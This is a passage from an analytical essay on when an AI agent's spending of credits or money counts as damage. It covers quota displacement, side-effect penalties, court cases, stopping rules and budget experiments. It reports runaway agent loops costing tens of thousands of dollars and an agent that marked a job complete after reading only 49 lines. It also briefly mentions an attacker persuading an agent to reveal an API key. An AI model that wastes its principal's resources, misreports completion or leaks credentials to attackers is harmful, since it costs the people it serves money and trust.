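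A monthly quota is restored only at the next reset, so an agent that exhausts it on the 3rd leaves colleagues without it for nearly four weeks, compared with a day or two on the 29th. If unused credits expire at the reset, an agent that uses only spare ones displaces no work, now or later. OpenAI's prepaid credits last a year, so a test of harm to other work has to count work the team will do months from now.

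The principal can top up the account at any time, so other work stops only until somebody does. That may take a few minutes in office hours, or all night if the credits run out at midnight. With automatic reloading, other work may not stop at all, and the loss is the price of the new credits.

### One team's quota

Suppose a team has 1,000 credits for a 30-day month, and its ordinary work needs 25 a day. After ten days, 750 credits remain and the team needs 500 of them for the other twenty days, which leaves 250 spare. An agent now starts a run on something else. The table shows what happens if the team's work is worth $4 per credit, first if the team can't get more credits before the reset and then if it can buy them at $1 each:

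| Credits the run takes | Credits left | Days of work without credits | Loss if the team can't buy more | Loss if credits cost $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 550 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 300 | 450 | 2 | $200 | $50 |
| 500 | 250 | 10 | $1,000 | $250 |
| 750 | 0 | 20 | $2,000 | $500 |

More exactly, let b be the balance when the run starts, n what other work needs before the reset, and c what the run takes. The run then leaves other work short by

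max(0, n + c − b) − max(0, n − b)

credits. The subtraction removes any shortage that would have happened without the run. If the team had needed 900 credits with 750 left, it would have run out anyway, and the agent shouldn't get the blame for those 150.

For each missing credit, the team loses the value of the work or the price of a replacement, whichever is less, since it wouldn't pay $1 for a credit to do work worth 60 cents. Any delay adds to the loss. If the team needs 250 replacement credits at $1 each, approval takes two days, and each day of stoppage costs $80, the loss is $250 + $160 = $410.

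So the ordinary price of used-up credits is usually only an upper limit on what their absence costs, apart from delay. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a theft from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An attacker persuaded one of its agents to reveal a key to a model provider's service and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits would have been worth about $600,000. By the other-work test, the loss would be that large only if METR needed all of those credits and had to replace them at full price. (A thief's use is wrongful whether or not anyone else needed the credits, which is one reason the test suits a principal's own agents better than intruders.)

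The $4 in the example is an average, and the loss depends on which work goes undone. Suppose half of the team's work is worth 50 cents a credit and half is worth $7.50. If the team learns of the agent's 500-credit run on day 10, it can drop the less valuable half of its remaining work and lose $125. If it learns of the same run on day 20, when no credits are left, it can't do the last ten days of mixed work and loses $1,000.

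A run can also harm other work and still leave the principal better off overall. If the 500-credit run fixed a fault that was costing the company $3,000, most principals would give up $1,000 of routine work for it. The test measures the loss to other work, which then has to be weighed against what the run achieved.

### Measures of side effects

Researchers have formalised a similar comparison for reinforcement learning agents, which learn to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. A reward for carrying a box across a room gives the agent no reason to avoid a vase in its path, and the designer can't list everything the agent should leave alone. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) proposed defining side effects by the later tasks they interfere with. Breaking the vase counts as a side effect because someone may later want to put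 flowers in it.

Their agent gets an extra reward in each state s, equal to

β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × V(i, s)

where F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and V(i, s) measures how easily the agent could do that task starting from s. If the task would take N steps, V is γ to the power N, with γ a little below 1. An impossible task has a V of zero. The weight β sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one, and D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that.

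The measure distinguishes delay from prevention. Suppose each step is a day and γ is 0.99. A one-day job then has a value of 0.99. If the agent uses up the quota and the job must wait ten days for the reset, the value falls to 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. If the job becomes impossible, the value falls to zero, a loss about ten times as large.

On its own, this reward can make an agent interfere with other people. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent takes the sushi off the belt because eaten sushi can't be used in future tasks. Similarly, an agent rewarded for keeping credits available might suspend a colleague's job to stop it from using them.

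Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had followed a default, such as doing nothing, since the start of the task. If a future task would take N′ steps from the baseline, its value becomes γ to the power of N or N′, whichever is larger. The agent can no longer gain by preserving things that would have been lost anyway, and it loses reward only if it leaves a future task harder than it would have been by default. Applied to the quota, this method compares the team's position after the run with its position if the run had never started, as the other-work test does.

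The answer still depends on which future tasks the designer includes. Krakovna and colleagues give every possible end state equal probability. If the balance is part of the state, each credit the agent spends puts the states with higher balances out of reach, so the measure wrongly counts even spending the 250 spare credits as a side effect. If each future task is instead a single day's work, the measure misses the harm from the 500-credit run, because the 250 credits left are enough for any one day.

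The second error is to assume that if simple tasks remain possible, complicated ones will too. Krakovna and colleagues expect this because an agent that breaks neither of two vases can also do a task that needs both. The assumption fails for consumables, since 250 credits can pay for any one of the next twenty days but not for all of them. It would be better to treat one day's work, two days' work and so on up to twenty as equally likely tasks. A 200-credit run would then leave every task possible, while a 500-credit run would make ten of the twenty impossible before the reset.

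The paper's experiments use small grids, and the closest one to spending is a game in which the agent collects coins, which disappear when taken, and may push boxes into corners on the way. One agent got an extra reward for being able to return to the starting state. It lost that reward as soon as it took a coin and then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. In the two-box version, it trapped two boxes per episode, as many as an agent with no extra reward. The future-task agent trapped none, although a more scalable approximation trapped 0.53 on average. This is a good argument against treating irreversibility as the test for damage, since every spent credit is gone for good. But the game doesn't show that the agent would leave enough of a shared supply for others, because the researchers counted only trapped boxes and not missing coins.

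The reward can also miss harm to others because, as *Be Considerate* (2021) notes, it depends on the agent's "own ability" to complete future tasks. An agent with a second key could empty the shared account, finish the team's work itself, and lose no reward, even though its colleagues were locked out.

### Comparing each step with doing nothing

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a related measure called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary objectives besides its real one. For each objective i, Q(i, s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that objective. The penalty for an action is

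Σ |Q(i, s, a) − Q(i, s, nothing)|

where "nothing" means staying idle for one step. The agent's reward is its normal reward minus λ times this penalty, after dividing the penalty by a scale factor. The designer sets λ according to how cautious the agent should be.

Suppose the only auxiliary objective is to do the team's remaining work, worth $4 per credit, and ignore the scaling and any discount for time. With 750 credits left, the attainable total is $2,000. The first 250 credits the agent spends don't reduce that total, so they carry no penalty. Each credit after that reduces it by $4, so a 500-credit run accumulates a penalty of $1,000, as in the table.

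The objectives don't have to be chosen this carefully. In the experiments, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one environment five were enough to prevent the side effect. Actions that harm one objective tend to harm many others. Using up credits should have this effect, because almost anything a team might want from its agents requires some. However, random objectives could also make the agent too reluctant to use spare credits if some of them reward having as many credits as possible.

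Comparing one step at a time works badly when spending comes later, as when an agent starts a background program that will draw 500 credits over the following week. Turner and colleagues simulate several idle steps after each option and compare the results, which can catch the decision to start the program if the simulation runs far enough ahead. Krakovna and colleagues found that once the program is running, doing nothing means letting it run, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving it on. Their own baseline goes back to the start of the task, which gives the agent a reason to shut the program down.

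That baseline has a drawback too. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back, because the vase would have been destroyed without its intervention. Similarly, an agent rewarded for cancelling a wasteful job might restart it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe. For a cancelled job, the reward would have to depend on the job staying cancelled.

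The two measures also treat gains differently. Krakovna and colleagues penalise only losses, so an agent that drains an account and then refills it with the principal's money may register almost no side effect. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well, mainly because an agent that avoids being switched off gains the ability to pursue nearly every objective. Their penalty would discourage an agent from buying itself more credits, even if others could use them.

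Attainable utility preservation produced the best outcome in each of five small test environments, while an earlier measure by Krakovna and others failed in two. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method also scales to complex environments. These results aren't evidence about agents with real accounts, where nobody can list all the possible states or simulate what colleagues will do next week.

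### The accounting agent

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes an agent that ran up a large bill and disrupted other work at the same time. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the incident disrupted active business transactions. No attacker was involved.

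That comes to about $3.30 a call and more than $830 a minute. Agents using Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's highest standard tier could spend only about a tenth as fast, so the company either had unusually high limits or was also paying for something besides ordinary model calls.

Help Net Security doesn't explain how the agent disrupted the transactions, and what the case shows depends on how it did. If the loop used up a rate limit or quota that the payment software also needed, the disruption is the kind of harm the other-work test covers. But the agent may have changed or locked records that the transactions depended on. That would be ordinary damage to a system, and it could have happened on the first call, at a cost of $3.30.

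*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) favours the second explanation. Churchill writes that the company was a global financial-services provider, that the loop began when a tool failed on a corrupted value, and that the agent had permission to write to the billing databases. He attributes these details to the Mandiant report, but he seems to have inferred the link between write access and the disruption himself.

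Either way, the $50,000 and the disrupted transactions are separate losses. If the payments went through a few minutes late and nobody lost money from the delay, the damage would be only slight by the other-work test, even though this was one of the most expensive hours reported for any agent.

### What courts made of borrowed server capacity

Around 2000, American courts had to decide whether using someone else's spare computing capacity harms the owner. The legal claim was trespass to chattels, which covers interference with movable property. The owner normally has to show more than minor interference, for example that the property lost quality or value, or that they couldn't use it for a substantial time.

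In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), the defendant ran a website that let people search many auction sites at once. Its software sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, at most around 1.5% of the requests eBay received. eBay didn't show that this had slowed its site. A federal court in California still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, because the software had taken some of eBay's capacity, however little, and because the combined requests could slow or crash the site if other companies did the same.

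The California Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six waves of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The emails used some of Intel's capacity but didn't damage or slow its computers. The court held, four to three, that this wasn't trespass to chattels, which requires actual or threatened damage to the system or impairment of its functioning. It treated the eBay decision as a case about threatened impairment. Intel also cited the time its staff spent reading the emails and trying to block them, but the court didn't accept that as an injury to the computers.

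Since the eBay court was applying California law, the later decision carries more authority. It fits the other-work test well, because under it, using capacity that nobody else needs does not injure the computer system. The comparison is limited, though, because both disputes involved outsiders and because server capacity is more like a rate limit than a quota. Whatever a request uses is available again a moment later, whereas a small use of a monthly quota today can still matter three weeks later.

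The eBay court's worry about many small users applies to shared quotas. Suppose the team has 250 credits to spare and ten agents each take 50. Together they take 500, which leaves other work 250 credits short. If any one agent had not run, the shortage would have been 200, so by that test each agent displaced 50 credits. But those displacements add up to 500, twice the actual shortage. If we instead count the runs in order, the first five did no damage and the last five did all of it, though all ten behaved alike.

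The order in which the agents start is probably the better guide for judging a single run. When the sixth agent starts, the balance is exactly the 500 credits that the team needs, so anything it takes will leave the team short. Order is less useful when all ten start at once. No single run is then an obviously bad choice, and the fault lies mainly with whoever let ten agents draw on one quota without dividing it or reserving a share for other work.

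### Displacement that nobody could foresee

One objection to the test is that it makes damage depend on luck. Suppose agents in two identical teams each take 500 credits on day 10. In one team, a client cancels a project two days later, so the team no longer needs the missing credits. In the other, the project continues, and ten days of work on it go undone for lack of credits. Both agents did the same thing with the same information, but only the second displaced other work, so the test counts only the second as causing damage.

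The test can avoid this by counting the displacement that was foreseeable when the agent spent the credits. Contract law has a similar rule. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), an English mill stayed idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the company making a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the mill might have had a spare shaft and the carrier had no reason to know that it didn't.

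An agent needs to know more than the team's average need to foresee displacement. Suppose the team's remaining work is equally likely to need 300 credits or 700. The average is still 500, and a run that takes 200 of the 750 credits leaves enough to cover it. But if the team needs 700, it will be 150 credits short. The expected shortage is therefore 75 credits, which amounts to $300 at $4 a credit, or $75 if the team can buy more at $1. The agent should go ahead with the run only if the task is worth that much.

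Krakovna and colleagues treat chance differently. In their example, someone enters a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. They want to compare the agent's effect with what that person was actually going to do, not with an average over the possibilities, though they admit that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. Their approach makes sense for measuring how much harm occurred, which a company would want to know when dividing up the cost afterwards. Judging the agent's decision requires looking at how much work it could foreseeably displace. On that basis, the agents in the two teams did equally badly, even though one of them happened to do no harm.

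An agent can usually find out the account's balance and reset date, but it may have no way of knowing what its colleagues have planned. It is hard to blame the agent for harm to other work if nobody has told it that the account is shared and it has no easy way to find out.

### Waste of spare resources

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the test misses waste that doesn't affect other work. An agent that repeats a failing command all night may spend $2,000 from an account holding a million dollars. The principal has paid for nothing, but because no other work stops or waits, the loss does not count as damage under the test.

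That result is reasonable for credits that are about to expire. If the team in the example had 200 credits it would never use, a pointless run that spent them left the team no worse off. Money is different because it doesn't expire, and the $2,000 would still have been there next year.

Widening the test to include everything the principal might have bought with the money doesn't help. A productive run that costs $2,000 rules out the same purchases as the loop, so both would count as equally damaging. They differ in what the principal got in return, which the test doesn't measure.

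## Does it matter whether the spending was getting anywhere?

The progress test compares the agent's spending with what the agent could expect to get for it. Spending becomes damage when the agent continues after further spending is no longer worth the cost.

The test fits the decision an agent faces during a run. An agent that has spent $6 can't get it back, so it can only decide whether to spend the next 50 cents. The task's usual cost, the remaining budget and colleagues' needs don't show what those 50 cents are likely to buy. They often buy very little, since success rates in Bai and colleagues' coding runs levelled off as costs rose.

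### The value of more computation

Around 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of when to stop computing, called rational metareasoning, which means reasoning about how much to reason. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates its central quantity, the value of computation. This is how much the agent can expect its decision to improve if it performs a computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all of that computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act on the best option it has found.

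One of the problems in that paper is deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. If the danger to a city is already so clear that more calculation could not change the decision, the calculation is worthless, even if it improves the forecast. Liu (1999), summarizing a chapter by Russell and Wefald in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, lists this as one of two reasons not to compute. The other is that the time it takes outweighs the gain.

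Russell and Wefald's computations have no effects outside the machine, but some of an agent's actions do. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison of costs and benefits to agents that operate graphical interfaces. It notes that such an agent may have to act on its environment just to observe it, and that a tool can change things as well as return information. A step can therefore be worth taking for the work it completes, and any harm it might do counts against it.

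### A worked example

Suppose a solution is worth $20 to the principal and each try costs 50 cents. A try is worth making if its chance of success is above 1 in 40, because a 1-in-40 chance of $20 is worth 50 cents.

The agent has no idea how hard the problem is, so it starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p) to the power n, and averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 failures is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that the next try fails too, so the chance that it succeeds is

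1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

| Failures so far | Spent so far | Chance that the next try succeeds | Expected gain from a 50-cent try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 1/2 | $10.00 |
| 8 | $4.00 | 1/10 | $2.00 |
| 18 | $9.00 | 1/20 | $1.00 |
| 37 | $18.50 | 1/39 | $0.51 |
| 38 | $19.00 | 1/40 | $0.50 |
| 98 | $49.00 | 1/100 | $0.20 |

The agent should stop after 38 failures, when it has spent $19 and another try is worth no more than it costs. The chance of 38 failures in a row is only 1 in 39, and an agent that follows this rule makes 4.2 tries on average, at a cost of $2.11. A run that spends $19 without succeeding costs nine times the average and might well fail the expected-cost test, even though each of its 38 tries was worth making.

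The stopping point depends on what the agent believes at the start. If it puts its chance of success at 1/10 for the first try and 1/(n + 10) after n failures, it should stop after 30 failures, having spent $15. A real agent should usually stop sooner, because later turns tend to cost more.

The rule in this example looks only one try ahead. *Selecting Computations* (2012) warns that such rules tend to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. For instance, reading a log file for 50 cents won't fix a fault, but it might give the next 50-cent step a 60% chance of doing so. The two steps together would then cost $1 and be worth $12 on average, but an agent that considered only the first step would never open the log. The worked example avoids this problem because every failure lowers the chance of success, so if the next try isn't worth its price, no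 later one will be.

Models that revise their own answers face a similar choice about when to stop. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that Hammar and colleagues (2026) derived a stopping threshold for such models that doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

### Persistence and loops

Now suppose the agent runs a command and gets an error, but doesn't know whether the error is permanent. Say there is a 91% chance that it is, about the share that Iannillo and colleagues found. If it isn't permanent, we assume each retry has an even chance of working. The first retry then has a 4.5% chance of success, which is worth 90 cents if the solution is worth $20. If it fails, the error is more likely to be permanent, and a second retry is worth only 47 cents. So the agent should retry only once.

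An agent that tries 38 different fixes is being persistent, because it learns something about the problem from each failure. If it runs the same command 38 times, it has nothing left to learn after the first few errors and is in a loop.

Similarity between steps is only a rough guide to whether an agent is making progress, since a repeated check on a server can return new information and a reworded search can have no chance of succeeding. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, recommends software that compares each tool call with earlier ones and stops the run at the second identical call, or the third for tools that an agent has reason to call repeatedly. This takes little compute and would catch many loops, but it would miss the reworded searches.

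### The $47,000 conversation

Anhaia's title refers to the best-known story about agents going in circles. The engineer Teja Kusireddy told it in a 2025 Medium post, *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises it. The company GetOnStack had four agents that helped users research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither could end the exchange. It reportedly continued for 11 days before anyone noticed.

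Okodi writes in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* that every health check passed during those days. That is plausible, because ordinary monitoring detects crashes, errors and delays, and the agents were exchanging messages without any of these.

If the story is accurate, it is a clear case for the progress test. The first request for clarification may well have been worth its price, since a better question can lead to a better answer. But after hundreds of exchanges without a result, one more was very unlikely to help the user. At that point the spending would have failed the test, whatever the bill was and whether or not the company had set a budget.

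The amount of money is much less certain. The reported weekly model costs were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, a total of $25,658. Okodi says the other $21,342 was for infrastructure and computing that the original post didn't itemise, while Anhaia treats the entire $47,000 as the cost of model calls. Going by the published figures, the loop can't account for the whole $47,000. If it ended with the fourth week, it began during the third, and those two weeks together cost $24,640, some of which presumably paid for useful research.

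Other details have become more definite as people retold the story. Anhaia says that the Medium post mentions only "four LangChain agents" (LangChain is a framework for building agents) and that the news site Tech Startups gave them the roles of research, analysis, verification and summary. Goryachev dates the Tech Startups report to 14 November 2025 and says it relays Kusireddy's account. Okodi calls the roles in his own version illustrative, but RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* presents the same four as fact. In Anhaia's version, one agent sends almost the same request in every cycle, but in Okodi's reconstruction each round produces new text and new objections to it, so software that looks for identical messages would have missed the loop.

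Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* is a condensed republication of the post that gives the same total and the same 11 days. None of these retellings adds an invoice, a log or a second witness. Kusireddy also had a commercial interest in the story. ZenML calls the post partly a product pitch, because GetOnStack was developing a platform with built-in spending and loop limits. A Stackforce profile of a "Teja K.", who says he wrote a widely read piece on a $47,000 incident, lists him as a founding engineer at GetOnStack since August 2025. Okodi is also building a monitoring product. The $47,000 figure therefore rests on the word of one person with an interest in the story. The story may still be true, and ZenML notes that the technical problems match known ones.

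### Spending to become more certain

An agent can also waste money after it has finished its task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI converts more and more of the world's resources into infrastructure for pursuing its goal, at the expense of everything else people value. He called this "infrastructure profusion."

This could clearly happen if the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom argued that it could also happen with a limited goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the AI can't be certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its memory may be faulty. If it cares only about success and not about the resources it uses, it always has a reason to count again and to build a better machine for counting.

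Bostrom's reasoning about a hypothetical superintelligence also applies to an agent that keeps testing a finished repair, though an agent with a company's credit card can do far less. Suppose a working repair is worth $20, there is a 20% chance that it is faulty, and each 50-cent check halves that chance by finding and fixing faults. The first check reduces the risk from 20% to 10%, which is worth $2. The second reduces it to 5%, which is worth $1. A third would be worth only the 50 cents it costs, so the agent should stop after two. No number of further checks could add more than $1, the value of removing the remaining 5% risk, but an agent that gives no weight to cost would keep paying for them.

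Several common stopping rules don't solve this problem, or solve it only for agents that have already succeeded:

| Rule | Search for something that doesn't exist | Endless checks on a finished job |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the task is certainly done | Never stops | Never stops |
| Stop when 95% sure of success | Never stops | Stops |
| Never repeat an identical step | Continues with new queries | Continues with new checks |
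| Stop at a fixed cap | Stops, perhaps much too late | Stops, perhaps much too late |
| Stop when further steps aren't worth their price | Stops | Stops |

The 95% rule also doesn't prevent extravagant plans. Bostrom pointed out that an AI whose goal is to be 95% sure of success could still choose one, since a plan that makes success almost certain also meets the requirement. The rule has to end the run when the agent reaches 95%, and something else has to restrict how it gets there.

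Putting a price on each step works better. *Selecting Computations* proves that if every computation has the same positive cost, the best policy stops with probability one. The average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information (what it would be worth to know everything relevant) divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information is worth $20 and a step costs 50 cents, the best policy takes at most 40 steps on average, though a single run can take many more.

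This protection depends on the agent having the right figures. If an agent treats a subscription quota as free, it counts its cost as zero, and the proof doesn't apply. If the agent in the worked example thought the solution was worth $2,000 instead of $20, it would keep trying through 3,998 failures and spend $1,999. A cap is still useful against such mistakes, even though it allows waste up to the limit.

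### Failed exploration

A sensible search that finds nothing isn't damage, as in the earlier example of four $300 runs. Anyone applying the progress test therefore has to judge each step by what the agent knew at the time.

Judging steps in hindsight can be much stricter. Liu and Li define a step's contribution as the difference between what the run achieved and what it would have achieved with that step replaced by a baseline. They count a run's cost as out of proportion to its results if some feasible alternative would have achieved at least as much for less money. This comparison is useful for finding savings for the next run, and they recognise that difficult tasks require a lot of exploration. But it is too strict a test for damage unless "feasible" means a run the agent could have chosen with what it knew at the time.

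Suppose an agent knows that a fault is in one of ten files, all equally likely. Inspecting a file costs 50 cents, and finding the fault is worth $20. The agent finds it in the seventh file. The first six inspections cost $3 and look wasted in hindsight, but each was worth making at the time. The first had a 1-in-10 chance of finding the fault, so its expected value was $2. Each file without the fault improved the odds for the next, and by the seventh the chance was 1 in 4. Unlike the failures in the worked example, these were a reason to continue, because the agent knew that the fault had to be in one of the remaining files.

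The same standard applies to lucky results. If an agent runs a hopeless command for the fiftieth time and it works because somebody happened to fix the server, the success doesn't justify the 48 retries before it.

Judging by what was known at each step could also excuse too much, since an agent can always predict that the next try will work. The test should use the chance of success that the evidence supported, whatever the agent predicted. The evidence includes anything the agent could easily have found out, such as a wrong password reported in an error message. After 38 failures with no new information, an agent has no grounds for expecting an even chance that the next try will work.

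Somebody also has to decide what the result is worth, which is a harder problem. In the worked example, halving the value to $10 moves the stopping point to 18 failures, and doubling it to $40 moves it to 78. A principal who has never thought about the value will find it hard to say whether the thirtieth try was damage. The clearest cases don't depend on the value, though, because if the agent can't succeed or learn anything from a try, the try isn't worth 50 cents, however much the result is worth.

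It would also be unreasonable to expect an agent to do this calculation before every step, because the calculation uses tokens too. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that choosing the best possible sequence of computations would take an impractical amount of computing. An agent that already reasons well would often do worse with perfect metareasoning (reasoning about which computations to do) than with none, because it would use more compute to reach the same solution. Some metareasoning can be better than either extreme. For example, an agent might review its progress after every ten steps. If the review uses as many tokens as one step, it adds 10% to the total and limits a loop to about ten steps, as long as the agent recognises the loop.

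Researchers have tried to train models to make this judgement. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a training reward, based on Russell and Wefald's value of computation, that is meant to make a model use less computation on easy questions than on hard ones. Models don't necessarily take a task's stated value into account. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* cites work by Fan and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models had to divide a token budget among tasks worth different numbers of points, and the points only weakly affected how they divided it.

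## Can an agent tell that it is overspending, and what should it do?

An agent can follow a spending rule only if it can tell, during the run, how much it has spent and how much more it will need. Software can easily report what the agent has spent, but recent experiments suggest that agents make poor use of that figure and are bad at estimating what they still need.

### Spending too much and giving up early

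In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs that were too big to do by asking a language model about each item. One job was to judge how well the product matched the shopper's search in about 2.6 million pairs. Having Claude Opus 5 judge each pair separately would have cost roughly $17,000. Each agent had a budget of five million tokens, ten hours and a graphics processor, so it had to find a method that fit within those limits, such as training a small model or writing a program. It could check its remaining budget at any time and had been warned in its instructions that the run would end when the budget ran out.

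Ten models attempted three jobs twice each. In 21 of the 60 runs, the agent kept going until the software stopped it at the token limit. Eight of those 21 runs used the whole budget without delivering the required file of answers. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned "keeping an eye on the budget". It then started a script that labelled thousands of examples with one model call after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. An agent can't monitor its spending while it waits for a script unless the script monitors the spending too.

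The researchers repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but no cut-off. Some average scores rose a lot:

| Model and job | With cut-off | Without cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, judging search results | 0.198 | 0.272 |

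A score of 0.500 on the detection job is no better than guessing, and the benchmark also assigns it to a run that delivers nothing. The gains from lifting the limit are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers reran from scratch only the runs that had hit it, and runs chosen partly for going badly tend to go better the second time. Lifting the limit also didn't help everywhere. The agent did clearly worse than the same model answering items one at a time in 48 of the original 60 runs, and still did in 47 after the reruns.

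Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake and spent too little. In one run, its file reader showed the first 49 lines and a notice that there were more. The agent concluded that the job had 49 items, answered those and marked the job complete. It had used about 1% of its budget, with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so no spending limit would have caught the failure.

### What a stated budget changes

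In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) tested budgets on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or sent it back. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and regular updates on how many were left, and once without a budget or updates. With the budget and updates, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461.

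The token budget can't explain the whole difference. Agents with a budget were also limited to three rounds of revision, compared with six for agents without one. They used on average only 7% of the 50,000 tokens allowed, so the token limit itself can rarely have stopped them. A few runs with very high token use also seem to have raised the average for agents without a budget, since the standard deviation for that group was about 73,000 tokens, twice the mean.

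The agents solved 42 problems without the budget and 37 with it. Ye and Tan note that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a 70-problem experiment could easily miss a real loss of this size. If the loss is real, the agents saved about 436,000 tokens for each solution they lost. At Opus 5.5 prices, those tokens would cost between $1.74 (all input) and $8.72 (all output). The budget would then be worthwhile for a principal who values a solution at $1, but not for one who values it at $20.

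A budget should also affect what the agent buys. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions, a budget and a price list in made-up units. A local search cost 18 units and a deep research tool cost 260. For 115 of the questions, only the deep research tool could find the answer. Answering one of these cost about 322 units in total. With a budget of 202 units, GPT-5.4 sensibly never used the tool, because it couldn't afford to. But it used the tool for only one question when the budget was 370 units, and for only three when it was 644.

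Gemini 2.5 Pro was more wasteful when it had a bigger budget. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, it used deep research 1.4% of the time with a budget of 90 or 240 units, and 19.4% of the time with 480.

An agent can also spend little and still get poor value. Across all tasks, GPT-5.4 spent an average of 97 units per task and Claude Sonnet spent 207. But GPT-5.4 succeeded within budget on 3.9% of tasks and Sonnet on 24.0%, so GPT-5.4 spent about 2,500 units per success and Sonnet about 860. Stronger models have come out since, and Wu and colleagues ran each question only once per budget, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

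Showing the agent a running count of its remaining budget seems to help a little. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents hard questions to research on the web. Without a count, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its limit was 30 or 100, and gave up with most of its budget left. With a limit of 100, adding the count raised its accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Accuracy also rose for the other two models and on the other two sets of questions.

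The count doesn't necessarily make an agent spend less. When the limit was ten searches, Gemini used more of its allowance with the count than without it, spending 6.8 cents per question instead of 5.2. Its accuracy was also higher, at 12.8% instead of 10.3%.

Skill at abstract budgeting exercises may not carry over to real work. *AllocBench* (2026) reports that leading models could divide up a budget in such an exercise but failed when they had to decide whether to build a tool that would reduce the resources needed for later tasks.

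### Recognising a hopeless run

To stop a failing run in time, an agent has to recognise that the run is failing. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded runs by five models on four kinds of task. It then replayed each run, one turn at a time, to the model that had produced it and asked how much more the run would spend or whether success had become impossible. For every model and every kind of task, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of the time the models still rated success as possible after the run had used 60% of its budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth.

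Even so, ending each run as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some runs that the models had declared impossible later succeeded.

Stopping early can lose more than it saves. Suppose a run costs $2, 40% of runs fail, and stopping early halves the cost of the failed runs. That saves an average of 40 cents per run. But if stopping early also lowers the success rate by three percentage points, and a solution is worth $20, it loses an average of 60 cents per run. An agent that thinks its run is hopeless should therefore usually tell the principal before giving up, unless the task is worth little or nobody is available to answer.

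Training may improve the warnings. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether attempts at a box-pushing puzzle would succeed, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the remaining cost was harder, and even after further training, only 47% of the model's estimated ranges contained the true figure.

A simple calculation can sometimes predict an agent's total spending as well as the agent can. In a simulated warehouse with a fixed number of turns, Lin and colleagues found that projecting the average spending per turn forward to the end often predicted the total about as well as the models did.

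### Estimates and notice

Since agents tend to notice trouble late, their duty to report it shouldn't depend only on their own judgement. The US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), contain a useful model. FAR's *Limitation of Cost* (1984) is a clause for contracts in which the government reimburses a contractor's costs up to an agreed estimate. The contractor must notify the government in writing in either of these situations:

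- It expects that its costs over the next 60 days will take the total past 75% of the estimate.
- It has reason to believe that the whole job will cost more than the estimate, or substantially less.

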